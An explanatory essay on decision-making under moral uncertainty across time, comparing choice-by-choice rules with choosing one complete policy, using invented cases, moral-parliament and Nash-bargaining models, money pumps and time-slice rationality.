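# Moral uncertainty over time: choosing one action at a time or one complete policy

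## Moral uncertainty and the two ways of deciding

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about facts. For example, a person might know everything relevant about farming and still not know whether it is wrong to eat pigs. Even so, she has to decide what to eat. Philosophers who work on the problem ask what she should choose, given how plausible she finds each moral view.

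The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* traces the question of how to act under moral uncertainty to a dispute among seventeenth-century Catholic theologians. The Jansenists wanted people to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while some Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Sustained work resumed only after Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject the question because they think what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on her opinions about them. Everyone else in the debate assumes that her opinions matter in at least one sense of "should".

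Most of this literature considers one choice at a time. But people make many choices over their lives, and their moral views change between them. So a morally uncertain person must first decide what to apply a decision rule to. She can apply it to each choice as it arises, using the moral views she holds at the time. Or she can apply it once, to choose a policy for her whole future that specifies what to do if her views change.

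### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, introduce the standard rules with an example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry for dinner. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her confidence among four moral views. Human Welfare is a utilitarian view on which only human wellbeing matters. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs and many other animals, but treats the welfare of clams as negligible. Animal Welfare counts every animal, including clams. No Pork is a rule-based view that always forbids eating pork.

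| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible |

The percentages are Kira's credences. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1, so her credence in Human Welfare is 0.4.

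The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory in which you have the most credence. Under this rule, Kira orders the pie. The rule is easy to use, but its verdicts depend on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Each variant gets only 9%, so egoism becomes her favourite theory, and the rule may require her to do something she is 90% sure is wrong.

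My Favourite Option avoids this because one picks the option most likely to be permissible, whichever theories permit it. That probability is 50% for the linguine (30% plus 20%), 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry, so Kira orders the linguine. Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. The wrong dish means slightly less pleasure for Kira if Human Welfare is true, but it means that animals suffered and died for her dinner if Animal Welfare is true.

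Accounting for stakes requires a measure of choiceworthiness, which is how strongly a moral theory favours an option on that theory's own scale. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means multiplying each theory's score for an option by one's credence in that theory, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. MEC is modelled on how economists and decision theorists handle uncertainty about facts.

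Newberry and Ord give no numbers for the dishes, but invented ones show how the rule works. Suppose Kira gets one more unit of pleasure from linguine than from curry, and one more from the pie than from linguine, and that all three utilitarian views value her pleasure equally. No Pork ranks linguine and curry equally, so it doesn't affect that comparison. Linguine then leads curry by 0.8, which is one unit of pleasure times the combined credence of the three utilitarian views. It loses 0.1 for every unit of harm to clams, because only Animal Welfare counts that harm, so curry wins if the harm is greater than eight units. The pie starts 1.6 ahead of curry and loses 0.4 for every unit of harm to pigs, so it falls behind curry if that harm is greater than four units, even before No Pork is counted. Newberry and Ord also think MEC would plausibly favour the curry.

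The arithmetic was straightforward for three of the four theories because they share a unit, human pleasure, but No Pork doesn't use that unit. To include No Pork in the pie's score, Kira would need an exchange rate, which is the number of units of one theory's choiceworthiness that equal one unit of another's. The rate would let her compare the badness of breaking an absolute ban on pork with the pleasure of eating linguine. Philosophers have proposed several ways of fixing such rates but don't agree on any of them. Another objection to MEC, called fanaticism, is that it lets a theory with enormous stakes determine the decision. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Under MEC, a person with even a very small credence in this theory could have to live by it.

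### The moral parliament

In 2009 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published a different idea that he had been developing with Toby Ord. A thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, reproduces his sketch. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. A theory's delegates, even if few, can still win on the issues they care about most by giving way on others. In Bostrom's illustration, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism lives selfishly, except that she donates part of her income to research on risks to human survival.

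Under ordinary majority voting, fifty-one delegates could ignore the other forty-nine. To prevent this, Bostrom proposes a benign deception. The delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, but the option with the most votes wins. Because every vote appears to change the odds, even a large bloc has a reason to offer concessions to a small one. Newberry and Ord call the lottery version proportional chances voting, and they keep Bostrom's deception. Bostrom admitted that much was missing from his proposal. He wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but could not fully define it, and he had no rule for setting the agenda.

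For Kira's decision, Newberry and Ord imagine a hundred delegates, with 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. They judge that the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, since no one strongly objects to it. They offer this as a reasonable assessment, not a derivation, and it looks doubtful for a dinner considered on its own. Human Welfare ranks the curry last, so its delegates would be giving up a chance of pie and getting nothing in return. Vertebrate Welfare's delegates prefer linguine. Animal Welfare's delegates badly want the curry but have nothing to trade for support, because they were going to vote for it anyway. The imagined lottery also gives the pie's sixty opponents no reason to unite, because the pie appears to have a 40% chance whichever other dish they vote for. If No Pork's delegates vote for the curry, the pie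 wins with 40 votes, against 30 each for linguine and curry.

A participant in the LessWrong thread made the general point with a starker case, in which there is only ever one decision to make. One theory holds that option A is vastly worse than B, another holds that A is slightly better, and the second theory is slightly more probable. Any parliament seems bound to choose A. Somebody replied that the delegates might negotiate before knowing which decisions would come up, and agree on a rule covering all of them. In Kira's case, too, Animal Welfare's delegates could secure the curry if they had a vote on something else to trade for it. The parliament's sensitivity to stakes comes largely from such trades, which require more than one decision.

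Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and keep the bargaining, which lets them write the idea down exactly. They borrow the Nash bargaining solution from economics. Call the theories 1 to n, let pᵢ be the credence in theory i, and let uᵢ(a) be the choiceworthiness of option a according to that theory. The rule is to choose the option a that makes this product as large as possible:

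(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

The numbers d₁ to dₙ make up the disagreement point, which gives each theory's payoff if there is no bargain. Each bracket is therefore a theory's gain from the bargain, and an option is eligible only if no theory's gain is negative. The credences are the exponents, so a more probable theory has more influence on the choice.

The product is appealing for two reasons. First, it needs no exchange rates between theories. Measuring one theory's choiceworthiness in units half the size doubles that theory's gain for every option, so the same option still wins. Second, splitting a theory into two identical copies doesn't change the result, because x^0.2 × x^0.1 = x^0.3. The product therefore avoids the problem with counting theories that My Favourite Theory faced.

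The rule also tends to select compromises. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.7 on both. The disagreement point is zero for both theories. The rule selects the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%.

The disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails, is hard to specify for moral theories. When a firm and a union fail to agree, there is a strike, but moral theories do not really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list three candidates without settling on one: the "anti-utopia" point, where every theory's score is the lowest it could be given the available options; the "random dictator" point, which is each theory's expected score if a lottery weighted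 by credence picked one theory to decide everything; and an outside baseline, such as doing nothing. They tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is worse than at least one version of MEC.

### Actions, plans and complete policies

A second invented case involves decisions at two different times. Kira now has credence in just two views, 0.6 in Human Welfare and 0.4 in Animal Welfare. In March she orders lunch for fifty colleagues, either pork pies or curry. In April she orders her own birthday dinner from the same two dishes. Between the two orders, a friend will give her an argument that animals matter morally, and she thinks it has an even chance of persuading her. If it does, her credence in Human Welfare will drop to 0.4. If it doesn't, she will count that as evidence against Animal Welfare, and her credence in Human Welfare will rise to 0.8. The average of the two is her current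 0.6, as it has to be, because if she expected her credence to fall on average, she should have lowered it already. A change in credences after new evidence or argument is called a credence update.

The colleagues hardly care what they eat, but Kira cares a great deal about her birthday. So on Human Welfare's scale, the pies are better than the curry by 1 in March and by 9 in April. The pies mean fifty portions of pork in March but only one in April, when Kira's pleasure partly offsets the harm. So on Animal Welfare's scale, the curry is better by 9 in March and by 1 in April.

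"Order curry for the office" is an action, while "Curry for the office, then pie on my birthday" is a plan because it specifies choices for later situations, in this case one. A complete policy gives an action for every situation Kira could face, including every credence update she can foresee. She could face three situations (March, April if persuaded, and April if unpersuaded) and has two dishes to choose from in each, so there are eight complete policies, two of which matter here.

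| Situation | Credence in Human Welfare | Separate votes | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, office lunch | 0.6 | pies | curry |
| April, argument persuaded her | 0.4 | curry | pie |
| April, argument fell flat | 0.8 | pie | pie |

The "separate votes" column shows what Kira does if she convenes a new parliament for each meal. With two theories and two dishes, the blocs have nothing to trade within a single meal, so the larger one wins. My Favourite Theory gives the same results. In the "swap" column, the Human Welfare bloc gives up the office lunch, which matters little to it, and gets its choice at the birthday dinner whatever the friend says.

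To see how each theory rates the two policies, we calculate each policy's expected score under that theory, assuming the theory is true. This assumption changes the probability that Kira is persuaded. By Bayes's rule, it is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 if Animal Welfare is true and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 1/3 if Human Welfare is. If we count each theory's score from zero, the worst it could get, separate votes give Human Welfare an expected score of 1 from March plus two thirds of 9 from April, or 7 in all, and give Animal Welfare 0.75. The swap gives each theory 9. These figures are theory-conditional expectations, and they show that separate voting has produced a dominated plan, meaning that another available plan has a higher expected score under every theory with positive credence.

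The shortfall also occurs if Kira applies the Nash rule separately at each meal, with the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, so majority rule is not the cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, with two theories and two opposed options, this amounts to a lottery in which each theory's preferred option has a chance equal to the credence in that theory. Kira therefore gives the pies a 60% chance in March and a 40% or 80% chance in April. The expected value is then 6.6 on Human Welfare and 4.1 on Animal Welfare, well short of 9 on each theory.

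If she applies the same rule once, to complete policies, she chooses the swap. Its product is 9^0.6 × 9^0.4 = 9, compared with about 2.9 for separate votes, and no other policy or mixture of policies has a higher product. She also chooses the swap if the random dictator point replaces the anti-utopia point. Under MEC, she chooses the swap when deciding one meal at a time, provided a unit on Animal Welfare's scale is worth between one sixth of a unit and six units on Human Welfare's.

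The middle row of the table's last column is the uncomfortable case. The friend's argument has convinced Kira that Animal Welfare is more likely than not to be right about how animals matter, but she still eats a pork pie because of a bargain she struck when she thought otherwise.

### The dilemma

The clearest short statement of the problem is a comment on an October 2014 LessWrong post, in which Wei Dai asked whether bargains between one's moral theories could still hold after the uncertainty that prompted them was gone. The commenter set out two ways of reading the moral parliament. On the first, the parliament decides only the next action, or the actions within some limited period, and votes are distributed anew for the next choice. It will then miss trades across time that are better according to every theory, as Kira's separate votes did. On the second, the parliament chooses once,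 for all time, among all policies for handling future choices. This makes it even harder to apply in real life than it first looked, and leaves unexplained what happens when a person learns more about ethics and her credences change.

To address the last point, the commenter suggested letting the delegates bargain over policies that contain a branch for every way the credences could change, with each branch weighted by its probability. Kira's table is a small example, with one argument and two possible reactions to it. The commenter didn't say whose probabilities to use. The calculation above used each theory's own, supposing that theory to be true. With Kira's even chance instead, separate votes give Human Welfare 5.5 and Animal Welfare 0.5. The swap still wins easily here, but if the numbers were closer, the choice of weights could determine whether it wins.

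Newberry and Ord raise much the same issue when they ask how large a decision to put before the parliament: a single meal, dinners in general, or everything one might ever do. Deciding narrow questions separately can lead to a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below some other sequence. The problem shrinks as the decisions get broader and disappears if one "omnibus" decision covers everything, but that decision is intractably complex and offers little or no practical guidance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call a description of a decision a small-world model if it covers one choice alone, and a grand-world model if it covers many choices together. They regard the grandest model as the most fundamental but completely impractical to use.

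These two papers are mainly about breadth, or how many choices to consider together. Newberry and Ord take the person's credences as given when the parliament meets, and largely put aside the question of when to hold new "moral elections". The comment adds that these credences will change, which makes choosing one complete policy harder to defend than breadth alone would. A very wide decision might only be difficult to compute, but if it also fixes how a person will act after she has changed her mind, it needs some account of why she should go along with it.

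The commenter still guessed that deciding everything at once was the better of the two, but granted that the parliament is less intuitive than it first appears either way. Newberry and Ord take a middle position. They accept that, if the parliament is the right approach, it may be right to use it for every decision, but they advise using it only where common sense suggests, for choices with real moral stakes and reasonably well-defined options.

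## The case for deciding one choice at a time

Under the swap, Kira eats the pie on her birthday even if her friend has persuaded her. If she decides about the dinner separately, using her April credences, she takes her friend's argument into account straight away.

Deciding one choice at a time is appealing mostly because it lets a person act on her current credences, which are her best judgement about which moral theories are true. Kira's April credences reflect everything she considered in March, plus an argument she hadn't heard then, so it is hard to see why she should use her March credences to order dinner.

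The method also takes little work. Kira compares two dishes in March and two in April, and never has to estimate the chance that her friend will persuade her. To choose among complete policies, she would need that estimate and one for every other moral argument she might come across. My Favourite Theory takes even less work, because Kira consults only one theory and needs no exchange rate between theories.

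### Options that are no longer open

Another argument appeals to a principle called decision-tree separability. A person's life can be drawn as a decision tree, a diagram that branches at every choice and every chance event. The principle says that only the branches she can still reach should affect what she chooses now. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, applies this principle to moral uncertainty, so that options that are no longer available do not affect which of the remaining ones a conscientious person may choose.

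Comparing two versions of Kira shows the appeal of deciding one choice at a time. Both arrive at the birthday dinner with the same credences and the same menu. One served curry at the March lunch as her half of the swap, and the other served it because the caterer had run out of pies. Neither can change what she served. If separability is true, whatever one may order at the dinner, the other may order too. The swap violates separability because it requires the first Kira to order the pie, while the second orders the curry based on her 0.6 credence in Animal Welfare. Anyone who feels that the first Kira owes Human Welfare its pie has to explain to whom she owes it, since the delegates are imaginary.

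The swap requires resolute choice, which means adopting a plan early and sticking to it even when it no longer looks best. Gustafsson objects that a resolute person ignores moral evidence that arrives after she has made her plan, which doesn't seem conscientious. He also objects that such a person gives one moment of her life authority over the later ones, and it is hard to say why that moment should have it. In his book *Money-Pump Arguments*, he adds that having once adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and he treats lost opportunities as sunk costs.

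A chooser can respect separability and still anticipate her later choices. A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were her only one. Someone who uses backward induction predicts what she would do at the last choice in the tree, then works backward, using those predictions to make each earlier choice. Both respect separability, because both consider only what lies ahead. Foresight doesn't change Kira's result. She could predict everything that follows and still serve the pies, because the office lunch affects neither the April menu nor her friend's argument.

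Separability is less plausible under some moral theories than others. If promises bind, what a person said last week can affect what she ought to do today, even though she can no longer change it. Gustafsson avoids this problem by assuming that the person is certain that some form of consequentialism is true, meaning that only outcomes matter, but many morally uncertain people aren't certain of that. One could include the history in the option's description ("order the pie, breaking a promise"), but if any history can be included, separability no longer rules anything out.

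### Time-slice rationality

A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that, as far as rationality is concerned, two time-slices of one person are related in much the same way as two different people. The first part of his view, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes you ought to have now do not depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes play the same role in your reasoning as your beliefs about other people's.

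One objection to deciding one choice at a time is that flip-flopping is irrational. Hedden imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without learning anything new. By contrast, nobody thinks physicists at a conference are irrational for defending a dozen different interpretations. It seems, then, that Frank must agree with himself over time, even though different people need not agree with each other. Hedden attributes the difference to evidence. The physicists at the conference have different evidence, whereas Frank's stays the same all day. If the physicists shared all their evidence, they would have to agree as well.

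Hedden's explanation of what is wrong with Frank works only if a body of evidence supports a single set of beliefs, which is a strong assumption when the beliefs are about moral theories. Two people can know the same arguments about animals and still weigh them differently. If both are reasonable, someone who alternates between their views every few hours is also reasonable at each moment, so the explanation fails.

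Hedden has two arguments for the view. In the first, a machine in New York scans a woman, vaporises her body, and builds exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is her, but we need to know only what evidence the Los Angeles copy has to work out what she ought to believe. We couldn't apply a rule that told her to stay consistent with her own earlier beliefs until we had settled whether the original woman's beliefs were hers. The second argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. The past matters only through its effects on that state. Hedden expects people who are rational at each moment to be fairly coherent over time as a result.

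That paper covers only belief, but Hedden (2012) makes the corresponding argument about action in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*. He argues that a person's options are the decisions she can make right now. Unless she can bind her later self, a series of actions spread over years is not one of those options, so it can be neither rational nor irrational.

Hedden accepts this consequence. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at twenty. The nobleman will inherit $100,000 at sixty, and he knows he will be a fervent rightist by then. He can sign a contract now that commits $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both. But at each age he prefers to make the gift he favors then, whatever he does at the other age,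 so he makes both. Hedden compares the nobleman at twenty and at sixty to the two prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. Kira's choices of pies in March and curry in April look rather similar to the nobleman's.

Not everyone thinks coherence can be a by-product. A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of finishing a bachelor's degree, which takes a stable commitment to one subject. Hedden could reply that a student who has completed two years of chemistry has a good present reason to continue. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) raises a narrower objection. It argues that at least one requirement extends over time, the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. If Kira resolves to give away a tenth of her income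 but never decides who should receive it, she seems to be at fault. Even if this objection succeeds, it would not by itself establish a duty to keep old moral bargains.

### A cycle among three theories

Time-slice rationality leaves open which rule Kira should apply to each choice, and some rules go wrong even if she never changes her mind. Majority voting among theories can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. MEC avoids such cycles as long as she keeps the same exchange rates between theories, because every option then has a single overall score.

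Suppose Kira is deciding whether to give her yearly donation to a clinic, a sanctuary for farm animals, or a forest reserve. She divides her credence among three invented theories. Welfare puts people first and animals second. Animal Rights ranks the clinic last because it uses drugs tested on animals. Wild Nature ranks the sanctuary last because its goats eat rare plants.

| | Welfare (40%) | Animal Rights (35%) | Wild Nature (25%) |
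|---|---|---|---|
| Best | clinic | sanctuary | forest |
| Middle | sanctuary | forest | clinic |
| Worst | forest | clinic | sanctuary |

The clinic beats the sanctuary by 65% to 35%, because Welfare and Wild Nature both rank it higher. The sanctuary beats the forest by 75% to 25%, and the forest beats the clinic by 60% to 40%. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied the same problem in elections. With these three rankings, the cycle appears whenever each theory has less than half of the credence.

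My Favourite Option has the same problem. When there are only two options, the one most likely to be permissible is the one ranked higher by theories that together hold most of the credence. Several more elaborate rules also reduce to majority voting in such cases. One that Gustafsson discusses rescales every theory so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. With two options, each theory's full credence therefore counts towards the option it ranks higher.

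A cycle lets someone take advantage of Kira. Say her donation is going to the clinic, and the administrator of the giving scheme offers to move it to the forest. She agrees, since the forest beats the clinic. He offers to move it to the sanctuary, and she agrees again. Then he offers to move it back to the clinic for a $5 fee, which is a waste according to all three theories but too small to change how they rank the causes. She pays and ends up where she started, minus $5. According to every theory she has any credence in, she should have stayed put. Philosophers call this a money pump, or a value pump when the loss is in moral value.

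### Foresight and self-regulation

If Kira knows the offers in advance, she can avoid losing money in this version. She can see that moving the donation to the sanctuary would lead her to pay $5 to move it back to the clinic. She prefers the forest to that outcome, so she stops at the forest and pays nothing.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that foresight doesn't stop. The donation again starts at the clinic. The administrator makes up to three offers, and the first one Kira accepts is final.

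| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she foresees | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clinic, less $5 | sanctuary | accept (65%) |
| 2 | sanctuary | forest | accept (75%) |
| 3 | forest | clinic | accept (60%) |

Working back from the third offer, Kira finds that if she refuses the first, the donation will end up at the sanctuary. So she pays $5 to keep it at the clinic, where it would have stayed for free if she had refused all three offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that a longer series of the same kind could cost her a million dollars, if a one-cent difference in price never changes which option she prefers.

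A well-known weakness of backward induction is that it usually assumes a person would keep choosing rationally, and trust herself to, even after making an irrational choice. This pump assumes much less, because the proof never depends on what Kira would do after an irrational choice. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first two offers. Kira could then trust herself to take the forest at the third. But refusing the second offer would then mean giving up the sanctuary for the forest, which her rule forbids, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first would therefore mean giving up the clinic less $5 for the sanctuary, which her rule also forbids.

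Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016) proposes a different escape, self-regulation. In Gustafsson's account, a self-regulating person avoids, if she can, any step that might lead through permissible choices to an outcome she wouldn't have picked from the full list at the start. Every option on that list loses to another, so picking from it takes a special rule. One such rule excludes an option only if a rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. This excludes the clinic less $5, which loses to the clinic at no charge, and leaves the other three. Refusing the first offer leads to the sanctuary, which the rule allows, so Kira refuses and keeps her money. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who defend MEC in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), cite Ahmed's reply with approval and doubt that value pumps prove much.

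Gustafsson's main answer is that the short proof above also works against self-regulating people. This may not persuade Ahmed's supporters, because the last step assumes that Kira can't rationally end up with the sanctuary when she could have had something that beats it, and self-regulation sometimes allows this. A second pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* looks harder to resist, although the book gives it less weight. Adapted to Kira's donation, it starts with a ticket that gives each cause an equal chance of the money. She can pay $5 to keep the ticket and receive no more offers. If she refuses, the administrator will offer after the draw to replace the winning cause with the one that beats it, for $10, and she knows she will accept. Refusing therefore amounts to the same lottery less $10, so she pays the $5. She wouldn't have picked either outcome from the full list, because the ticket at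 no charge was better than both, so self-regulation can't help her avoid one without leaving her with the other.

Someone who uses My Favourite Option is in this position even in the simpler pump. Given the full list, she would pick the clinic, which has a 40% chance of being the right choice. But neither accepting nor refusing the first offer leads to the clinic.

Hedden's thesis describes a money pump in which a person pays thirty cents to end up with the three pies she started with. He denies that such a loss is enough to show that her preferences are irrational. Gustafsson partly agrees. He thinks a series of choices can't be irrational if every choice, credence and preference in it is beyond criticism, because people can only make choices at particular times. But he also assumes that knowingly paying for what you could have kept for free is irrational, so he looks for a fault in the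 person's choices and attitudes, and finds it in her cyclic preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether being exploitable proves that anything is wrong with a person.

Defenders of separate choices who rely on Hedden to excuse losses over time can't easily reject My Favourite Option for leading to such losses. They can still object to the cycle itself, since Kira holds all three comparisons at once. When all three causes are available, each loses to another under majority voting, which is a problem even without a sequence of offers.

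### Why My Favourite Theory escapes

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014), count the rule's resistance to value pumps in its favour. Kira's favourite theory is Welfare, so under this rule she refuses every swap and fee, and the donation stays at the clinic. With any favourite theory that has a consistent ranking, she accepts a swap only if it takes her up the ranking, so no series of swaps can bring her back to where she started with less money. If the favourite theory has a cyclic ranking, value pumps can exploit the rule too, but Gustafsson blames the theory for that.

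My Favourite Theory still needs a way to count theories. Gustafsson and Torpman suggest treating two theories as versions of one if you are certain you will never face a situation where they recommend different acts. MacAskill's counterexample is someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure how much more, so she divides her credence among many versions, each less probable than utilitarianism. Even if every version recommends the same act, the rule requires her to follow utilitarianism. Gustafsson replies that if the versions obviously belong together, there must be a better way of counting theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. If the complaint is only that she is probably doing the wrong thing, it relies on My Favourite Option, which brings back the cycles.

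Overruling the favourite theory only when a very large majority is against it doesn't help either. Cycles become rarer as the required majority rises, but they can still occur. For example, there could be eleven equally probable theories and eleven options, with each theory's ranking shifted one place from the previous one's, as in Kira's table. Each option then beats the next with ten elevenths of the credence, or about 91%, and the last beats the first by the same margin.

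The 2014 counting rule also has a drawback, because it depends on which choices a person thinks she might face. In Newberry and Ord's example, egoism is slightly more probable than each of ten versions of utilitarianism. While she might still face a case that divides the ten versions, egoism counts as the most probable theory. Once she can no longer face such a case, the rule counts the ten versions as one theory with 90% probability. She could make a swap following egoism and later pay to reverse it following utilitarianism, although her credence in every version has stayed the same.

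Even with a better way of counting, My Favourite Theory is sure to avoid dominated plans only while the favourite stays the same. Kira's favourite changes from Human Welfare to Animal Welfare if her friend persuades her, so she would follow first one theory's ranking and then the other's. Gustafsson himself argued in 2022 that following the favourite through such changes can produce a dominated plan. Separate choices can also miss bargains that are better according to every theory. Anyone who still wants to decide one choice at a time has to find a rule that avoids these results, or explain why a person who makes each choice on her best current judgement is not at fault when they occur.

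## The case for choosing one complete policy

The main argument for choosing one complete policy is that it lets the delegates in a moral parliament make exchanges across choices. When a person settles each choice separately, the delegates have nothing to exchange, as in the example of Kira's two meals.

### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which the exchange is very valuable. Jenny faces two unrelated choices. The first is whether to kill one person or let two others die, and the second is whether to give $1 million to support homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, on which the best act produces the most wellbeing overall, and 50% in commonsense morality. On utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but where the money goes matters far more. On commonsense morality,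 helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk, but killing is far worse than letting die.

| Jenny's choices | Utilitarianism | Commonsense morality | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 | 1 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 | 0 |

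The last column uses −10 as the disagreement point for both theories because it is the lowest score for any of the four combinations under either theory. Each theory's gain is its score plus 10. Jenny's credences are equal, so the product is the square root of one gain times the square root of the other.

If Jenny applies the Nash rule to the killing alone, she gets a lottery weighted by her credences, as Kira did at each meal, so she tosses a fair coin. The scores in the table imply that this choice is worth 1 unit on utilitarianism and 19 on commonsense morality, but this difference doesn't affect the lottery. If she kills with probability q, the gains are q and 19 × (1 − q), and the 19 doesn't change which q maximizes their product. The donation works the same way with the theories reversed. All four combinations are therefore equally likely, and the average score is 0 on each theory.

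If she applies the rule once, to the four combinations and every lottery over them, she lets the two die and funds extinction work. This combination scores 9 on each theory and has a Nash product of 19, compared with 10 for the two coin tosses, and no lottery does better. The same combination wins for any credence in utilitarianism from 5% to 95%. In a parliament, the utilitarian delegates would vote against the killing, and the commonsense delegates would vote for extinction work in return. Newberry and Ord let delegates trade votes across motions in this way, but only if both motions are before the same parliament.

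Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the case as evidence against the Nash rule. Since nobody can consider all the choices of a lifetime together, they want a rule that gives much the same answer whether a person considers one choice or several. MEC passes this test as long as every theory treats the choices as independent. If Jenny counts one unit of utilitarian choiceworthiness as equal to one commonsense unit, MEC favours letting the two die and funding extinction work, each by 19 to 1, whether she takes the choices together or separately. So the case shows that someone who bargains should bargain over both choices at once, but it gives her no reason to prefer bargaining to MEC.

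### Bargains across time

Suppose Jenny has to decide about the killing today and about the donation next year. If she bargains over both today, each theory still has an expected score of 9. If she instead lets the two die today and bargains again next year, the commonsense delegates will already have what they most wanted, and the Nash rule will also give them a coin toss over the donation. That leaves utilitarianism with an expected score of −0.5 and commonsense morality with 9.5. Utilitarian delegates who expected this would refuse to give way today, and Jenny would be back to two coin tosses. The bargain is available only if she treats the two choices as one decision and then carries out the second half next year. She may have reason to regret carrying it out if her views change.

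Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* reaches similar bargains without the Nash rule. It models each moral theory as an economic agent who owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in the theory. The agents can spend their shares, trade them or sign contracts. If they have nothing to trade, the resources are split in proportion to the person's credences. For example, someone with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations divides her donations 60 to 40. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant developed a bargaining account of such proportional giving in 2025.

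In one of Lloyd's cases, a person has 100 units of a resource to spend now on D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. She has 50% credence in each of two theories, and these credences will never change. One theory values a unit spent on D at 10, on E at 2 and on F at 1. The other values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. Suppose each theory is represented by an agent who controls half of each budget. If the agents spend their shares separately, half of each budget goes to E, and the total value is 750 by either theory. If they agree to spend all of the first budget on D and all of the second on F, the total is 1,100 by either theory.

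The contracts can also depend on chance. In another case, the second 100 units have only a 20% chance of arriving. The person must spend the first budget on G or H and the second, if she gets it, on I or J. On one theory, each unit spent on J scores −16, so that theory's agent badly wants to control the second budget. With no contract, the expected scores are 0 for that theory and 100 for the other. In Lloyd's solution, this agent spends its half of today's budget on H, which the other agent prefers, and in return 75.21 of the later 100 units go to I. The expected scores rise to 35.71 and 114.71. The contract works like insurance, since this agent accepts a small, certain loss now for protection against an unlikely one later.

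A contract can just as easily depend on a change in the person's moral credences. Lloyd doesn't want old contracts to remain binding after such a change, but a complete policy needs a clause like this for every credence update the person foresees.

### A branch for each credence update

Suppose that, between her two choices, Jenny will read a book defending commonsense morality. She thinks it has an even chance of persuading her. Her credence in utilitarianism will fall from 50% to 20% if the book persuades her and rise to 80% if it doesn't. Her policy now needs two instructions for the donation, one for each reaction.

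By Bayes's rule, the probability that the book persuades her is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.2 if utilitarianism is true, and 0.8 if commonsense morality is. One policy is to let the two die today and fund extinction work next year unless the book persuades her. If utilitarianism is true, she has a 0.8 chance of remaining unpersuaded, so the policy's expected gain is 0.8 × 19 = 15.2. If commonsense morality is true, the expected gain is 19 from today's choice plus 0.8 × 1 from the donation, or 19.8. The next table compares this policy with one of funding extinction work whether or not the book persuades her. It also includes a more powerful book, which would move her credence in utilitarianism to either 2% or 98%.

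| Policy for the donation | Nash product, credence moves to 20% or 80% | Nash product, credence moves to 2% or 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction work in both branches | 19 | 19 |
| Extinction work unless persuaded | 17.3 | 19.3 |

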